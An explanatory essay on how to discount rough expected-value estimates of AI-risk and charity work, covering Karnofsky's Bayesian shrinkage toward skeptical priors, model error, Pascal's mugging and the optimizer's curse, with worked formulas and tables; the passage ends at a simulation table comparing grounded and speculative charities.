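# Discounting Expected-Value Estimates for Skeptical Priors and Model Error

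## Explicit expected-value estimates of AI risk work

To make an explicit expected-value estimate of how much good an action does, an analyst multiplies stated probabilities by stated payoffs, without correcting for how rough those inputs are. Some of these estimates imply that a small sum does more good reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe than it could anywhere else, because the payoff includes everyone who could live in the future if humanity survives. There are two arguments that donors should not take such figures literally. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed adjusting a rough estimate toward the range of values that seemed plausible before anyone made it. The philosopher Toby Ord, with Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, proposed allowing for the chance that the argument behind a figure contains a mistake.

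These estimates influence decisions about giving. *Introducing Impact List* describes a website that ranks people by the expected value of their donations, and under its default assumptions AI existential risk is the most cost-effective cause. The reasoning predates the current interest in AI. Karnofsky's 2011 GiveWell post, *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)*, mentions numerous people who held that charities working to prevent human extinction must be the best, since "any imaginable probability of success" would put them ahead.

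### Multiplying the inputs

The expected value of an action is the average of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. A programme with a 1% chance of saving 1,000 lives and a 99% chance of saving nobody has an expected value of 10 lives. Cost-effectiveness is the expected value per dollar spent. If the programme costs $50,000, it saves a life for $5,000 in expectation, which is about what good health charities achieve. GiveWell (2021, figures last updated in November 2025) estimates that saving a life costs $3,500 with vitamin A supplements and $5,500 with malaria nets, with its other two top charities in between.

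An estimate for AI risk work needs four inputs:

expected lives per dollar = (chance of catastrophe × share of that chance removed × lives at stake) ÷ cost

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, a philosophical defence of giving priority to the far future, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) put the chance of an AI-driven existential catastrophe over the coming century at 0.1%. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or another permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. They suppose that $1 billion of careful spending would lower this probability from 0.1% to 0.099%. That is a reduction of one in 100,000, so each $100 lowers the probability by one in a trillion. Their main estimate is that 10^24 future lives are at stake, in which case $100 does as much good as saving a trillion lives. On their most restricted count, 10^14 lives, it does as much good as saving 100. Spending the same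 $100 on malaria nets saves 0.025 lives.

Greaves and MacAskill write that there is "no hard quantitative evidence" to guide estimates like these for AI safety work. Their 0.1% is a deliberately low reading of expert opinion (the median in a survey of 352 AI researchers was 5%), and the 1% share is their own judgement.

Their paper also estimates the value of work on asteroids and pandemics, and its estimates are higher where the evidence is weaker. For asteroids, published estimates cover both how often large ones strike and the cost of finding the rest, which is at most $1.2 billion. Under the paper's main estimate of the number of future lives, spending $100 on that search adds 300,000 expected future lives. For pandemics, three methods put the risk of extinction this century anywhere from 1 in 600,000 to 1 in 50, and $100 adds 200 million lives. For AI, the only evidence is expert judgement,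 and $100 adds a trillion. AI may be the larger and more neglected danger, but rough estimates also vary more widely than good ones, so some will be very high for that reason alone.

Multiplying uncertain inputs also multiplies their errors. Suppose three inputs are each typically wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, independently of one another. On a logarithmic scale, the typical error of their product is √3, or about 1.7, powers of ten, which is a factor of about fifty.

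*What is the expected value of working on AI safety*, a student's 2026 calculation drafted with the help of an AI model, put the chance of AI catastrophe at 0.75% and attributed the number to the forecasting group Samotsvety. A member of the group pointed out that its estimate had been 25%, and the student could not say where the 0.75% had come from. The result is roughly proportional to this input, so the mistake alone understated the result by a factor of about 33. The student took another crucial input, the fraction of the risk that disappears with each doubling of research effort, from a range that a forum commenter had suggested, and knew of no empirical measurement to use instead.

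### How many lives are at stake

Many of the figures for future lives come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. The smallest excludes space settlement. If a billion people can live on Earth at any one time and the planet stays habitable for another billion years, the total is 10^18 years of human life, or 10^16 lives of about a century each. Space settlement raises the figure to at least 10^34 life-years. If future minds run mostly on computers, Bostrom's lower bound is 10^54 life-years, or 10^52 lives of ordinary length.

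Any of these counts can make a tiny reduction in risk look enormously valuable. On the Earth-only count, Bostrom values a reduction of one millionth of one percentage point (one part in 10^8) at 100 million lives or more. He then gives the 10^52 figure only a 1% chance of being right and considers a reduction of one part in 10^20. He concludes that even this is worth a hundred billion times as much as saving a billion lives, or 10^20 lives. His stated inputs multiply to 10^30 lives, so he understates his case by a factor of ten billion. At this scale, the error doesn't change the argument.

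Astronomical stakes, which count all the lives that could exist if humanity avoids catastrophe, rest on moral assumptions as well as physics. Bostrom assumes that the value of lives adds up, so that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life counts the same whenever it occurs and whether or not the person already exists. The stakes also depend on how one averages over possible futures. Greaves and MacAskill point out that the largest scenario to which someone gives any credence tends to determine the average. In their example, a 0.01% credence that biological humans fill the Milky Way adds at least 10^32 to the expected number of future lives, whatever one believes about the other 99.99%.

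Someone who counts only people now alive may still want to spend a good deal on reducing AI risk. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Charles Jones, 2025) starts from the amount people would pay to avoid a 1% chance of their own death, about $100,000 each. In most of its model's scenarios, spending at least 1% of GDP a year on AI risk is justifiable even if the welfare of future generations counts for nothing.

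### A $10 million programme

An invented case makes the effect of the two counts easy to follow. A programme costs $10 million, and an analyst estimates that it cuts the chance of existential catastrophe by one in a million. (The chance of catastrophe might be 1%, for instance, with the programme removing one ten-thousandth of it.)

The price is in line with guesses by people in this field. *Thresholds 1 what does good look like for longtermism* collects estimates from an online effective altruism forum. The answers cluster around $1 billion for each 0.01 percentage point of risk, or $10 million for one in a million. One contributor warned that such numbers were off-the-cuff and not at all robust. Greaves and MacAskill's cautious inputs imply a price ten times higher.

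With 8 billion people alive, a one-in-a-million cut in the risk saves 8,000 lives in expectation, at $1,250 each. If 10^16 future lives are at stake, it saves 10^10 lives, or 1,000 per dollar. The last column of the table compares the programme with a health charity that saves a life for $5,000.

| Lives counted | Expected lives saved | Cost per life | Good per dollar, relative to the health charity |
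|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion living people | 8,000 | $1,250 | 4 times |
| 10^16 future lives | 10 billion | a tenth of a cent | 5 million times |

In the first row, which counts living people, a donor who suspects optimism and cuts the estimate by three quarters would find the programme level with the health charity. In the second row, which counts future lives, the donor could cut the estimate by 99.99% and the programme would still come out 500 times better. The size of the discount therefore matters a great deal, as does whether it should grow with the claimed value.

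### Noise and regression to the mean

In a comment on Karnofsky's post, Ord used IQ tests to illustrate why a high estimate should be discounted. If someone scores 150 on one test, the best prediction for their score on a second is lower than 150, even though nothing was wrong with the first test.

IQ scores average 100 and have a standard deviation of 15. In a bell-shaped distribution, about two thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the average, here between 85 and 115. The square of the standard deviation is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Suppose that people's true levels follow the same curve. Then people with a true level of 140 outnumber those with a true level of 160 by about 85 to one. A score of 150 could come from someone at 140 who was lucky or someone at 160 who was unlucky, but it usually comes from someone at 140 because there are so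 many more of them. The luck does not carry over to a second test, so the score tends to fall. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

The prior is the spread of levels in the population, which the tester knew before seeing any score. Bayes's rule, the theorem for revising probabilities in light of evidence, combines the prior with the score to give the posterior, the spread of levels that remain plausible afterwards. The average of the posterior lies between 100 and 150. It stays near 150 if the test is precise, but moves most of the way back to 100 if the estimate error, the random gap between a score and the true level, is large. This movement toward the prior is called shrinkage, and Karnofsky proposes treating estimates of charitable impact in the same way.

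The test in this example is unbiased, and the word causes trouble. *How much do you believe your results* distinguishes two meanings. In the frequentist sense, a measurement is unbiased if it is right on average for a given true value:

E[measurement | true value] = true value

Here E stands for the average, and the bar means "given". In the Bayesian sense, the average runs the other way, over all the cases that produced the same measurement:

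E[true value | measurement] = measurement

The IQ test meets the first condition but not the second for anyone who scores 150, because people with that score have an average true level below 150. GiveWell describes donors who concede that their estimate is extremely rough but use it as the expected value because they consider it unbiased, as likely to be too low as too high. If they mean only that their method has no systematic error, that does not justify using the estimate as the expected value. It would be justified if they had already taken the prior into account, which Karnofsky accuses them of not doing.

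Model error, unlike noise, is a flaw in the theory, model or calculation behind an estimate that the estimate itself cannot account for. If the examiner marked the test with the wrong answer key, a score of 150 is almost no evidence about the person who took it, and the test's published margin of error does not reflect the mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg address model error by assigning a separate probability to the possibility of a flaw.

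The prior for IQ comes from a large body of test results, but no comparable record exists for programmes that reduce existential risk. Much of the later dispute is about what could be used instead.

### Correcting an estimate and rejecting expected value

People may distrust the $10 million figure for different reasons. One is bias, meaning that the inputs tend to be too high. In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, the philosopher David Thorstad aims to show how writers have inflated the value of existential risk reduction, and he opens with Bostrom's calculation from 10^16 lives. If he is right, the remedy is to put better numbers into the formula.

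Another objection is that, even if the numbers are right, we shouldn't always choose whatever has the highest expected value. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Greaves and MacAskill's paper illustrates this with their own AI example, saying it might seem fanatical to spend $1 billion for a 1-in-100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe when the same money could help many people with near-certainty. Greaves and MacAskill regard this as one of the most pressing objections to their view. They answer, among other things, that rejecting such gambles also has implausible consequences.

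Shrinkage and the allowance for model error apply even to estimates whose inputs have no known bias, and they don't change the goal of maximising expected value. Karnofsky told readers of the post that he aims to maximise expected good and is risk-neutral in giving, so he values a 1% chance of saving 100 lives as much as saving one life for certain. Ord thought the post conflated the goal with the calculation. He wrote that maximising expected value was not very controversial, provided that people calculated it correctly, and that the proper target of criticism was the use of raw, unadjusted figures.

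Dario Amodei, who worked out the mathematics for the post and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, thought the disagreement went further than that. He commented that expected value is fine as a goal but often a poor operating framework, because explicit calculations are too hard to do well and heuristics or intuition tend to be more reliable. Karnofsky largely agreed. He had examined many published estimates of charitable impact and had never seen a formal adjustment of the kind he proposed, and he doubted that anyone could make one reasonably in most cases. People who accept the logic of shrinkage can therefore still disagree about whether to apply it with a formula or by judgement.

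Karnofsky's example of a drowning child separates the goal of maximizing expected value from reliance on explicit estimates. A passer-by can save the child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but also makes a wild guess that $1,000 for medical research would save two lives. The explicit estimates favor the research by two lives to one. Karnofsky would save the child, and he doesn't need risk aversion to justify this, because the expected value of the research may be far below two lives once the passer-by allows for how rough the guess is.

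## Shrinking a rough estimate toward a skeptical prior

The passer-by should mark down the guess about medical research by an amount that depends on how rough the guess is and on what they already believed such spending could do. Karnofsky introduced the calculation with a simpler choice between two restaurants. A new restaurant has three reviews on Yelp, averaging 5 stars, and an older one has 200 reviews, averaging 4.75. The new one ranks higher by average rating, but Karnofsky thought it fairly clear that the older one should rank higher, since three good reviews could easily be luck.

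Yelp did not disclose how it dealt with this problem, but BeerAdvocate, a site that ranks beers, did. GiveWell quoted its formula in 2011:

weighted rating = [v ÷ (v + m)] × R + [m ÷ (v + m)] × C

Here R is the beer's average review, v is the number of reviews, C is the average across all beers (3.66 at the time), and m is a constant the site had set at 10. In effect, every beer starts with ten imaginary reviews of 3.66. A beer with a single five-star review gets 3.78, one with ten gets 4.33, and one with a hundred gets 4.88. With the same settings, the new restaurant would score 3.97 and the older one 4.70.

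The choice of m is a judgement call, and Karnofsky did not know what would justify 10 over 1 or 100. The restaurants keep their order for any m of 1 or more, but he recalled that the beer rankings had changed dramatically when the site lowered its setting. Charities are harder to adjust this way because nobody knows the average good they do per dollar, whereas BeerAdvocate has the average rating of its beers. It isn't even clear which reference class, or set of comparable cases, should supply the average. For a deworming charity, it might be other deworming charities, health charities, all charities or all altruistic spending.

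Karnofsky's argument about charity rests on four premises:

1. An explicit estimate of the good an action does is a noisy measurement of the true value.
2. Donors know something about how much good actions usually do before they see the estimate, and this knowledge gives them a prior.
3. Bayes's rule determines how to combine the two, and the less certain of them gets less weight.
4. In a rough calculation the error is large compared with the spread of the prior, and it is larger still when the claimed value is extravagant.

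If all four hold, a donor who wants to do the most good should often choose a well-supported estimate over a much higher one that is mostly guesswork. Critics have mostly questioned how skeptical the prior should be and whether errors grow with the size of the claim. They have rarely disputed the use of Bayes's rule.

Karnofsky also had less formal reasons, which he trusted more than the mathematics. If donors followed the highest figure, charities would have a strong incentive to announce that they ran high-value programmes and to disclose nothing that might lower the estimate. Donors would also have little reason to pay for a skeptical investigation of the leading option, even though they need one most when the evidence for a very large benefit is thin. He wrote that he would probably still object to explicit estimates if the formal argument were flawed.

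### The normal model

An estimate of a charity's impact has no review count, so Karnofsky measured its reliability by the standard deviation of its error. Amodei worked out the math in a short note for GiveWell. Suppose the true value of an action, t, has a normal prior (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation τ. The estimate, x, equals t plus a normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation σ.

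By Bayes's rule, the posterior probability of each value of t is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of getting the estimate x if t is the true value:

posterior(t) ∝ exp[−(t − μ)² ÷ 2τ²] × exp[−(x − t)² ÷ 2σ²]

Multiplying two exponentials adds their exponents. The terms that contain t add up to

−½ × [t² × (1/τ² + 1/σ²) − 2t × (μ/τ² + x/σ²)]

An exponent of this form, quadratic in t, belongs to another normal distribution. Completing the square gives its mean and variance:

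posterior mean = (μ/τ² + x/σ²) ÷ (1/τ² + 1/σ²)

posterior variance = 1 ÷ (1/τ² + 1/σ²)

The posterior mean is therefore an average of the prior mean and the estimate, each weighted by the inverse of its variance. When the prior mean is zero, the posterior mean is x × τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²). The fraction of the estimate that remains depends only on how large the error is compared with the spread of the prior.

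Karnofsky's example uses a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an estimate of 10. Zero represents the value of an average action, which may itself be positive. Values are measured in standard deviations of the prior, so an action worth 1 is better than about 84% of the alternatives.

| Standard deviation of the error | Adjusted value of an estimate of 10 | Standard deviation of the posterior |
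|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.995 |

With an error of 10, the donor's view barely changes. The other two rows involve estimates that would be very unlikely if the prior and the stated error were right. If both have a standard deviation of 1, estimates should typically fall within about 1.4 of zero, and one as high as 10 should occur less than once in a trillion times. A donor who saw such an estimate would have good reason to doubt the prior or the stated error before settling on 5.

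Under this model, BeerAdvocate's constant m should also equal the variance among reviews of the same beer, s², divided by the variance in quality between beers, τ². The average of v reviews has an error variance of s²/v, so the formula gives that average a weight of v ÷ (v + s²/τ²). A site with millions of reviews could calculate m from its own data.

Amodei's own example was about men's heights, which he took to average 69 inches with a standard deviation of 3. Someone measures two men with an instrument whose errors have a standard deviation of 30 inches, and gets 100 inches for Allan and 20 for Bob. The adjusted heights are 69.3 and 68.5 inches. The adjustment shrinks a fivefold difference to about 1%, so half of Allan's height is very probably less than Bob's full height. Amodei argued that, in the same way, a twofold difference between charities can matter more than a tenfold difference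 in estimated cost-effectiveness, provided that donors know about the twofold difference from a source that needs no such heavy correction.

Amodei's note applies the formula to the logarithm of cost-effectiveness, which suits estimates made by multiplying uncertain inputs. In doing so, it mistakenly treats an error factor as unbiased if its logarithm averages zero. A reader, Guy Srinivasan, pointed out that such a factor has a median of 1 but a mean above 1. For an error with a standard deviation of one power of ten, the mean is about 14. Srinivasan redid the calculation with a mean of 1 and found that high adjusted values were still very hard to reach when the measurement was uncertain enough. Changing the shape of the prior can affect the result much more than this correction does.

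### Pascal's mugging

Explicit expected-value reasoning goes wrong when someone is free to name the payoff. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, described the problem in a 2007 blog post, *Pascal’s Mugging*. A stranger threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to kill 3^^^^3 people unless you pay five dollars. The arrows stand for repeated exponentiation. Even 3^^^3, with one arrow fewer, is a tower of exponents more than seven trillion threes high. The threat is extremely improbable, but not improbable enough to offset so large a number, so the expected number of deaths is still enormous.

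Yudkowsky was thinking about an AI that used Solomonoff induction, a formal method that assigns lower prior probabilities to hypotheses that need longer programs to describe them. A few extra symbols can describe a vastly larger number, so the number of victims in a threat can grow much faster than the threat's probability shrinks.

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) turns the problem into a dialogue with the mathematician Blaise Pascal, whose wager held that an infinite reward in heaven justifies belief in God even if God's existence is doubtful. A mugger who has forgotten his gun offers to bring Pascal 2,000 times the money in his wallet tomorrow if Pascal hands it over now. Pascal had given him a one-in-a-thousand chance of keeping a promise, but replies that the chance is much lower for a sum that large. The mugger then claims magical powers and asks how likely he is to deliver whatever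 he promises, however extravagant. Pascal says one in ten quadrillion (10^16). The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so the mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion happy days. The expected gain is 100 days in exchange for one, and Pascal gives up the wallet. His defence was good until he agreed to a single probability for every promise, instead of letting the probability fall as the promise grew.

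Karnofsky's answer is that the size of the claim also affects how much error to expect. Suppose that life experience gives someone a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for the value of their actions. A stranger puts the value of some action at X, but the basis for this is so thin that the right figure could easily be 0 or 2X. Karnofsky represents this by an error with a standard deviation of X. Substituting σ = X into the formula gives

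adjusted value = X ÷ (X² + 1)

The adjusted value is 0.4 for a claim of X = 0.5, peaks at 0.5 when X = 1, and then falls to 0.4 at X = 2 and about 0.1 at X = 10. For large X, it is just under 1/X. The victim should therefore give less weight to a threat to harm 100 people than to a threat to harm one, and hardly any to a threat to harm 3^^^3 people. Karnofsky found that this matched his intuitions.

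The likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another, explains the result. When the error equals X, a claim of X is 1.65 times as probable if the true value is X as if it is 0. This ratio is the same for every X, but the prior density falls so fast that at X = 10 it is only about 2 × 10^−22 of its height at zero. A larger claim therefore needs much stronger evidence to be believed, but provides no more. A large claim also barely discriminates between the values that the prior treats as plausible. A claim of 10 favours a true value of 1 over a true value of 0 by a ratio of only 1.10, and a claim of 1,000 does so by only 1.001.

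### How fast errors grow with the claim

This defence depends on the error growing in proportion to the claim. If the error has a fixed standard deviation of 10, every estimate X shrinks to X ÷ 101. The adjusted value is then 0.1 for a claim of 10, 9.9 for a claim of 1,000, and about 9,900 for a claim of a million. The discount is severe, but it divides every claim by the same number, so a mugger can overcome it by promising more.

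Karnofsky used the same assumption in GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*, his second post on the subject, in November 2011. In a comment, Ord agreed that the error should grow with the estimate but doubted that it should grow so quickly, and suggested X/2 or the square root of X. The two suggestions have very different consequences:

| Claimed value X | Error fixed at 10 | Error √X | Error X/2 | Error X |
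|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 9.90 | 0.999 | 0.004 | 0.001 |

Halving the error moves the peak adjusted value from X = 1 to X = 2 and doubles it, but very large claims are still adjusted to almost nothing. With an error of √X, the adjusted value is X ÷ (X + 1), which keeps rising toward 1. The adjusted value eventually falls as X grows if the error grows faster than √X, and rises without limit if the error grows more slowly.

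Karnofsky defended the proportional rule because it keeps constant the chance that the right figure is zero or less. If an estimate of X has an error of X, that chance is 16%, however large X is. He thought this reasonable for back-of-the-envelope calculations, where raising an estimate from 5 standard deviations to 500 doesn't obviously change the chance that the true value is zero. If his own calculation for malaria nets had come out at $0.0001 per life saved, he would have suspected a mistake. He also thought that anyone who believed a higher estimate must always mean a higher adjusted value would be open to Pascal's mugging. This is too strong, since under Ord's square-root rule the adjusted value always rises with the estimate but never exceeds 1. A mugger who asked for very little might still succeed, but he would gain almost nothing by raising his promise from a thousand to a trillion.

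Another commenter, Ron Noble, noticed a problem with the proportional rule. A normal error is symmetrical, so under this rule a higher estimate of a charity's value also makes great harm more likely. An estimate of 1,000 with an error of 1,000, taken alone, implies a 2.3% chance that the true value is below −1,000. But a rough calculation that a charity does enormous good isn't usually evidence that it may do enormous harm. Karnofsky replied that the problem disappears if the model uses logarithms. He regarded the model as an illustration of his views, not a proof, and said that nobody had yet proposed a better one that led to different conclusions.

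*Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022) continues Bostrom's dialogue with a different kind of error. Pascal's friend Arnauld advises him to allow for mistakes in judging how likely a mugger is to be honest. In the simplest example, half of all muggers have a 10^−16 chance of being honest and half have a 10^−20 chance, but Pascal cannot tell them apart and guesses at random. Each mugger offers a prize that would be worth 1.5 wallets in expectation if Pascal's guess were right. When Pascal guesses the higher probability, the offer is really worth about 0.75 of a wallet, because half the time he has overrated the mugger. When he guesses the lower probability, the promised prize is 10,000 times as large, and the offer is worth about 7,500 wallets because half the time he has underrated the mugger. Pascal should therefore refuse the muggers who seem more honest and pay those who seem less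 so.

Russell then considers more realistic errors, which have a fixed spread on a logarithmic scale of probability. The resulting discount can be large but is always finite, so a large enough offer is still worth accepting. Karnofsky's answer assumes that the errors depend on how much the mugger promises, and here they do not. Allowing for mistakes in one's probabilities therefore stops the mugger only if the allowance grows with the promise.

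### More than one estimate

A donor who distrusts a rough estimate can look for others. Karnofsky's second post asks what happens if n independent estimates of the same charity all come out at X, each with an error of X. Averaging them reduces the standard deviation of the error to X ÷ √n, and the formula becomes

adjusted value = nX ÷ (X² + n)

When X = 10, the adjusted value is 0.1 with one estimate, 0.9 with ten, and 5 with a hundred. With n estimates, the adjusted value still rises and then falls as X grows, but it now peaks at √n ÷ 2, when X = √n. With ten estimates each, a charity rated at 3 has an adjusted value of 1.6, which beats the 0.9 of a charity rated at 10. The donor does better by looking for more evidence than for higher estimates when evidence is scarce, but the estimates become the better guide once it is plentiful.

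This works only if the estimates are independent, and Karnofsky thought that formal estimates of the same charity seldom are, because they tend to share data, assumptions and simplifications. If half the variance of each estimate's error comes from a common source, any number of estimates will leave at least as much error as two independent ones. For X = 10, the adjusted value then never rises above 0.2.

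GiveWell therefore looked for different kinds of evidence that might have contradicted a charity's account of its work, an approach it compared to investigative journalism. It preferred charities above a certain level of estimated cost-effectiveness but did not try to rank them beyond that level. In the discussion of his first post, Karnofsky compared malaria nets with deworming. Several randomised trials and large national campaigns had found similar benefits from nets, as measured by death rates, which are relatively reliable data. Deworming certainly reduced worm infections for a time, but the evidence that this improved people's health was much weaker. He knew of only one randomised study that tried to count the benefits to people outside the treated group, and it covered 75 schools in one area of Kenya. He treated these differences in evidence as differences in the size of the estimates'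 errors, although he could not quantify them.

Under Bayes's rule, the effect of evidence depends on its total strength, however many sources it comes from. Suppose two independent findings are each twice as probable if a charity's value is 3 as they are if it is 1. Together they have the same effect as a single finding that is four times as probable. One decisive test can therefore count for more than many weak ones. Repeated evidence about one step of a causal chain leaves the other steps as uncertain as before. For example, twenty trials showing that nets prevent malaria would not show that a particular charity delivers them. Karnofsky's n is a reasonable guide in his model because he assumes that every estimate is equally rough, but it would be misleading where one source is much better than the rest.

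### Flat priors and flat discounts

Some people try to avoid the adjustment by saying that they have a very weak or "uninformative" prior and can therefore take rough estimates more or less literally. In the formula, this means making τ so large that the estimate gets nearly all the weight. Karnofsky called this a mistake because it throws away information. Everyone has seen the results of some actions, if only their own, and so has some idea of how much good an action is likely to do. A prior based on that experience should be wide, but it can still matter when the estimate is even less certain. If the prior has a standard deviation of 10 and the estimate's error has one of 100, the estimate gets a weight of only 1/101.

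*Holes in Bayesian Statistics* (2020) makes a similar case about ordinary research. A flat prior implies that an estimate one standard error above zero has a 5/6 chance of having the right sign. That conclusion is much too strong, because such estimates often turn up when there is little or no real effect. A very wide prior gives nearly the same answer. In Karnofsky's model, the mugger's claim of X has a standard error of X, so it also lies one standard error above zero. Someone with a flat prior would think the true value 84% likely to be positive and would value the claim at the full X.

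In *A proposal for informative default priors scaled by the standard error*, van Zwet and Gelman (2020) argue that merely knowing a study belongs to the life sciences provides prior information, because thousands of other studies show how large effects tend to be relative to their errors. Researchers in the field often believe they have no such information when nobody has done quite the same study before. van Zwet and Gelman estimated priors from 86 replications of psychology studies and 178 late-stage clinical trials. For a result that just reaches conventional statistical significance, the psychology prior implies dividing the estimated effect by 1.7, and the clinical prior by 1.15. They also found that a broader reference class need not produce a wider prior, because the added studies may mostly have small effects. Their method supports Karnofsky's claim that an unusual case still has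 a prior, but it requires a large collection of measured results, which donors comparing charities mostly lack.

Other people accept that their estimates are probably too high and multiply them by a round figure such as 1%, 10% or 20%. Karnofsky objected that such figures bear no clear relation to how rough the estimate is, how strong the prior is or how far apart the estimate and the prior are. In the normal model with a prior mean of zero, multiplying by 10% is right only if the error's standard deviation is three times that of the prior, and multiplying by 1% is right only if it is about ten times. Anyone who uses the same percentage for every estimate is assuming that this ratio never changes.

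van Zwet and Gelman have a reason to expect a roughly stable ratio in their field. Researchers choose sample sizes that are just large enough to detect the effects they expect, so effects and errors tend to be of similar size. Nothing comparable connects the good a charity does with the roughness of someone's guess about it.

A flat discount can therefore be far too small even when it looks cautious. Someone who thinks the mugger's claim is 99.99% likely to be worthless still values a claim of one million at 100. With an error equal to the claim, Karnofsky's formula gives a value of one millionth, lower by a factor of 100 million. Karnofsky made the same complaint about Ord's paper on model error, which uses a single, apparently pessimistic, probability that an argument is flawed.

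A more ordinary case came from a 2010 exchange with Will Crouch (now William MacAskill) of Giving What We Can, a group that encourages donations to effective charities. Crouch argued that a deworming charity would still do very well even if the 26% of its budget spent on other activities achieved nothing, because the cost of a year of healthy life would rise only from $3.40 to $4.60. This allowance for waste is reasonable, but the calculation treats the $3.40 estimate as exact, and the uncertainty in that figure could easily matter more than the 26%.

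### Adjusting by judgement

Karnofsky had doubts about making the adjustment formally because of how he reached his own prior. He thought his mind drew on many reference classes at once, and that counting only what he could name and justify would make the prior less accurate. He recognised that people who rely on intuition risk believing what they want to, and preferred to state his intuitions openly so that others could challenge them.

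One reader, Jonah S., objected that the best charities may be better than others by many orders of magnitude, and that intuition is often insensitive to differences on that scale. Another, Tobi Fankhänel, cited 1979 research by the psychologist Robyn Dawes in which simple formulas predicted outcomes better than experts' overall judgement. Karnofsky accepted that this sometimes happens but doubted its relevance, because explicit expected-value estimates are often complicated and use guesses as inputs. Jonah's objection is harder to answer for existential risk, because the claimed differences are so large. If intuition cannot distinguish a thousandfold advantage from a millionfold one, it is an unreliable guide to how much of either to believe.

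Instead of a formula, GiveWell offered Karnofsky's rules of thumb. The more someone asks him to give or do, the more evidence he requires, because the action has to be better than what he would have done otherwise. When estimates differ widely, he considers how much of the variation could be error. He gives more weight to conclusions that rest on several unrelated lines of analysis. If an argument's implications conflict with common sense, he takes this as a sign that the claimed value may lie far outside his prior, and he hesitates unless the evidence is strong.

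His prior for charity is skeptical because he thinks it is hard to give well and because, in his experience, the more closely GiveWell examined a cost-effectiveness estimate, the more unwarranted optimism it found. Biased inputs may explain this pattern, but regression to the mean would also produce it, since GiveWell generally investigated charities that already had high estimates.

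## Choosing the highest estimate, and corrections used in practice

Anyone who picks the option with the highest rough estimate will usually get less value than estimated, even if each estimate is unbiased. Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). It is a form of regression to the mean that results from choosing the most extreme estimate. GiveWell ran into the problem with deworming, and since 2011 its staff and critics have argued about whether a formula can correct for it.

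### Why the winner disappoints

In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, three options all have a true value of exactly zero. An analyst estimates each one independently, with normally distributed errors that have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, so each estimate is right on average. But the highest of the three is above zero unless all three errors are negative, which happens one time in eight. It averages 0.85, so a decision-maker who takes it at face value expects 0.85 on average and gets zero. The average gap grows with the number of options, even though they are all still worth zero. It is about 1.5 with ten options, about 2 with thirty, and 3.2 with a thousand.

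Bias in individual estimates is a different problem from the bias caused by choosing the highest one. An analyst who always forgets overhead costs will overrate every option, and will overrate the winner again when re-estimating it. In Smith and Winkler's example, a second estimate of the winning option, made with fresh data, would average zero, its true value. The first estimate was too high only because it included the chance error that made the option rank first.

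The curse weakens as the options' true values move further apart. If the true values of the three options are spaced one standard deviation of the estimation error apart, the best option has the highest estimate 73% of the time, and the average disappointment falls from 0.85 to 0.54. If they are two standard deviations apart, the figures are 92% and 0.21. The original paper gave much smaller disappointments, 0.22 and 0.05, which Smith and Winkler corrected in 2007 after a reader noticed an error in their simulation.

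The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer’s curse* (2026) that choosing the option with the highest estimate may still be a good decision. When all the errors are the same size, that option is still the best bet. The inflated estimate does harm when someone uses it for another purpose, such as deciding whether to give at all, or comparing the winner with a charity whose value is well known. It also distorts the evaluation of plans that involve several choices. In 2007, Gelman and two colleagues found that an evaluator who takes the best-looking option at each branch of a decision tree and then averages those estimates will overestimate the value of the whole tree. A foundation would make this mistake if it forecast its total impact by adding up the estimates for the best-looking grant in each field.

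Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior and rank the options by their posterior means. Write x for the full set of estimates, tᵢ for the true value of option i, and mᵢ for its posterior mean:

mᵢ = E[tᵢ | x]

The decision-maker picks a winner, w, by looking only at x. Anyone who has x can already work out which option won, so that fact adds no information, and

E[t_w | x] = m_w

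On average, the winner's true value therefore equals its adjusted estimate, however many options it beat. A raw estimate is unbiased only in the frequentist sense, which doesn't help someone who knows x but not t. The result for adjusted estimates holds only if the prior and the stated errors are right. Otherwise the mᵢ are flawed too, and the curse also applies to them.

Luke Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* (2011) uses the example of someone showing Karnofsky a complex analysis in which work on AI risk has an astronomical expected value. Muehlhauser thought some skepticism would be justified, and called the Bayesian solution "rather straightforward".

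### Grounded and speculative charities

On 11 February 2026, the writer titotal posted a simulation of the curse on the Effective Altruism Forum, under the title *The best cause will disappoint you*. An imaginary evaluator compares 30 charities by lives saved per million dollars. The true values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 100, and the errors have a standard deviation of 50. In 10,000 runs, the charity with the highest estimate was the best one slightly more than half the time. Its estimate was too high by about 50 lives in the median run, or roughly 25%.

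The 25% follows from the normal model, which gives each estimate a weight of 100² ÷ (100² + 50²), or 0.8. The winner's true value therefore averages 0.8 times its estimate, so the estimate averages 1.25 times the true value. Adding more charities increases the overestimate in lives but not the percentage, which depends only on the two standard deviations.

titotal then made half of the charities "speculative". Their true values had the same spread as those of the other 15, the "grounded" ones, but their errors were four times as large. The table shows the averages that the normal model implies for the best-looking charity of each type.

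| | Grounded | Speculative |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of true values | 100 | 100 |
| Standard deviation of errors | 50 | 200 |
| Highest of 15 estimates | 194 lives | 388 lives |
| True value of that charity | 155 lives | 78 lives |
| Weight on the estimate | 0.8 | 0.2 |

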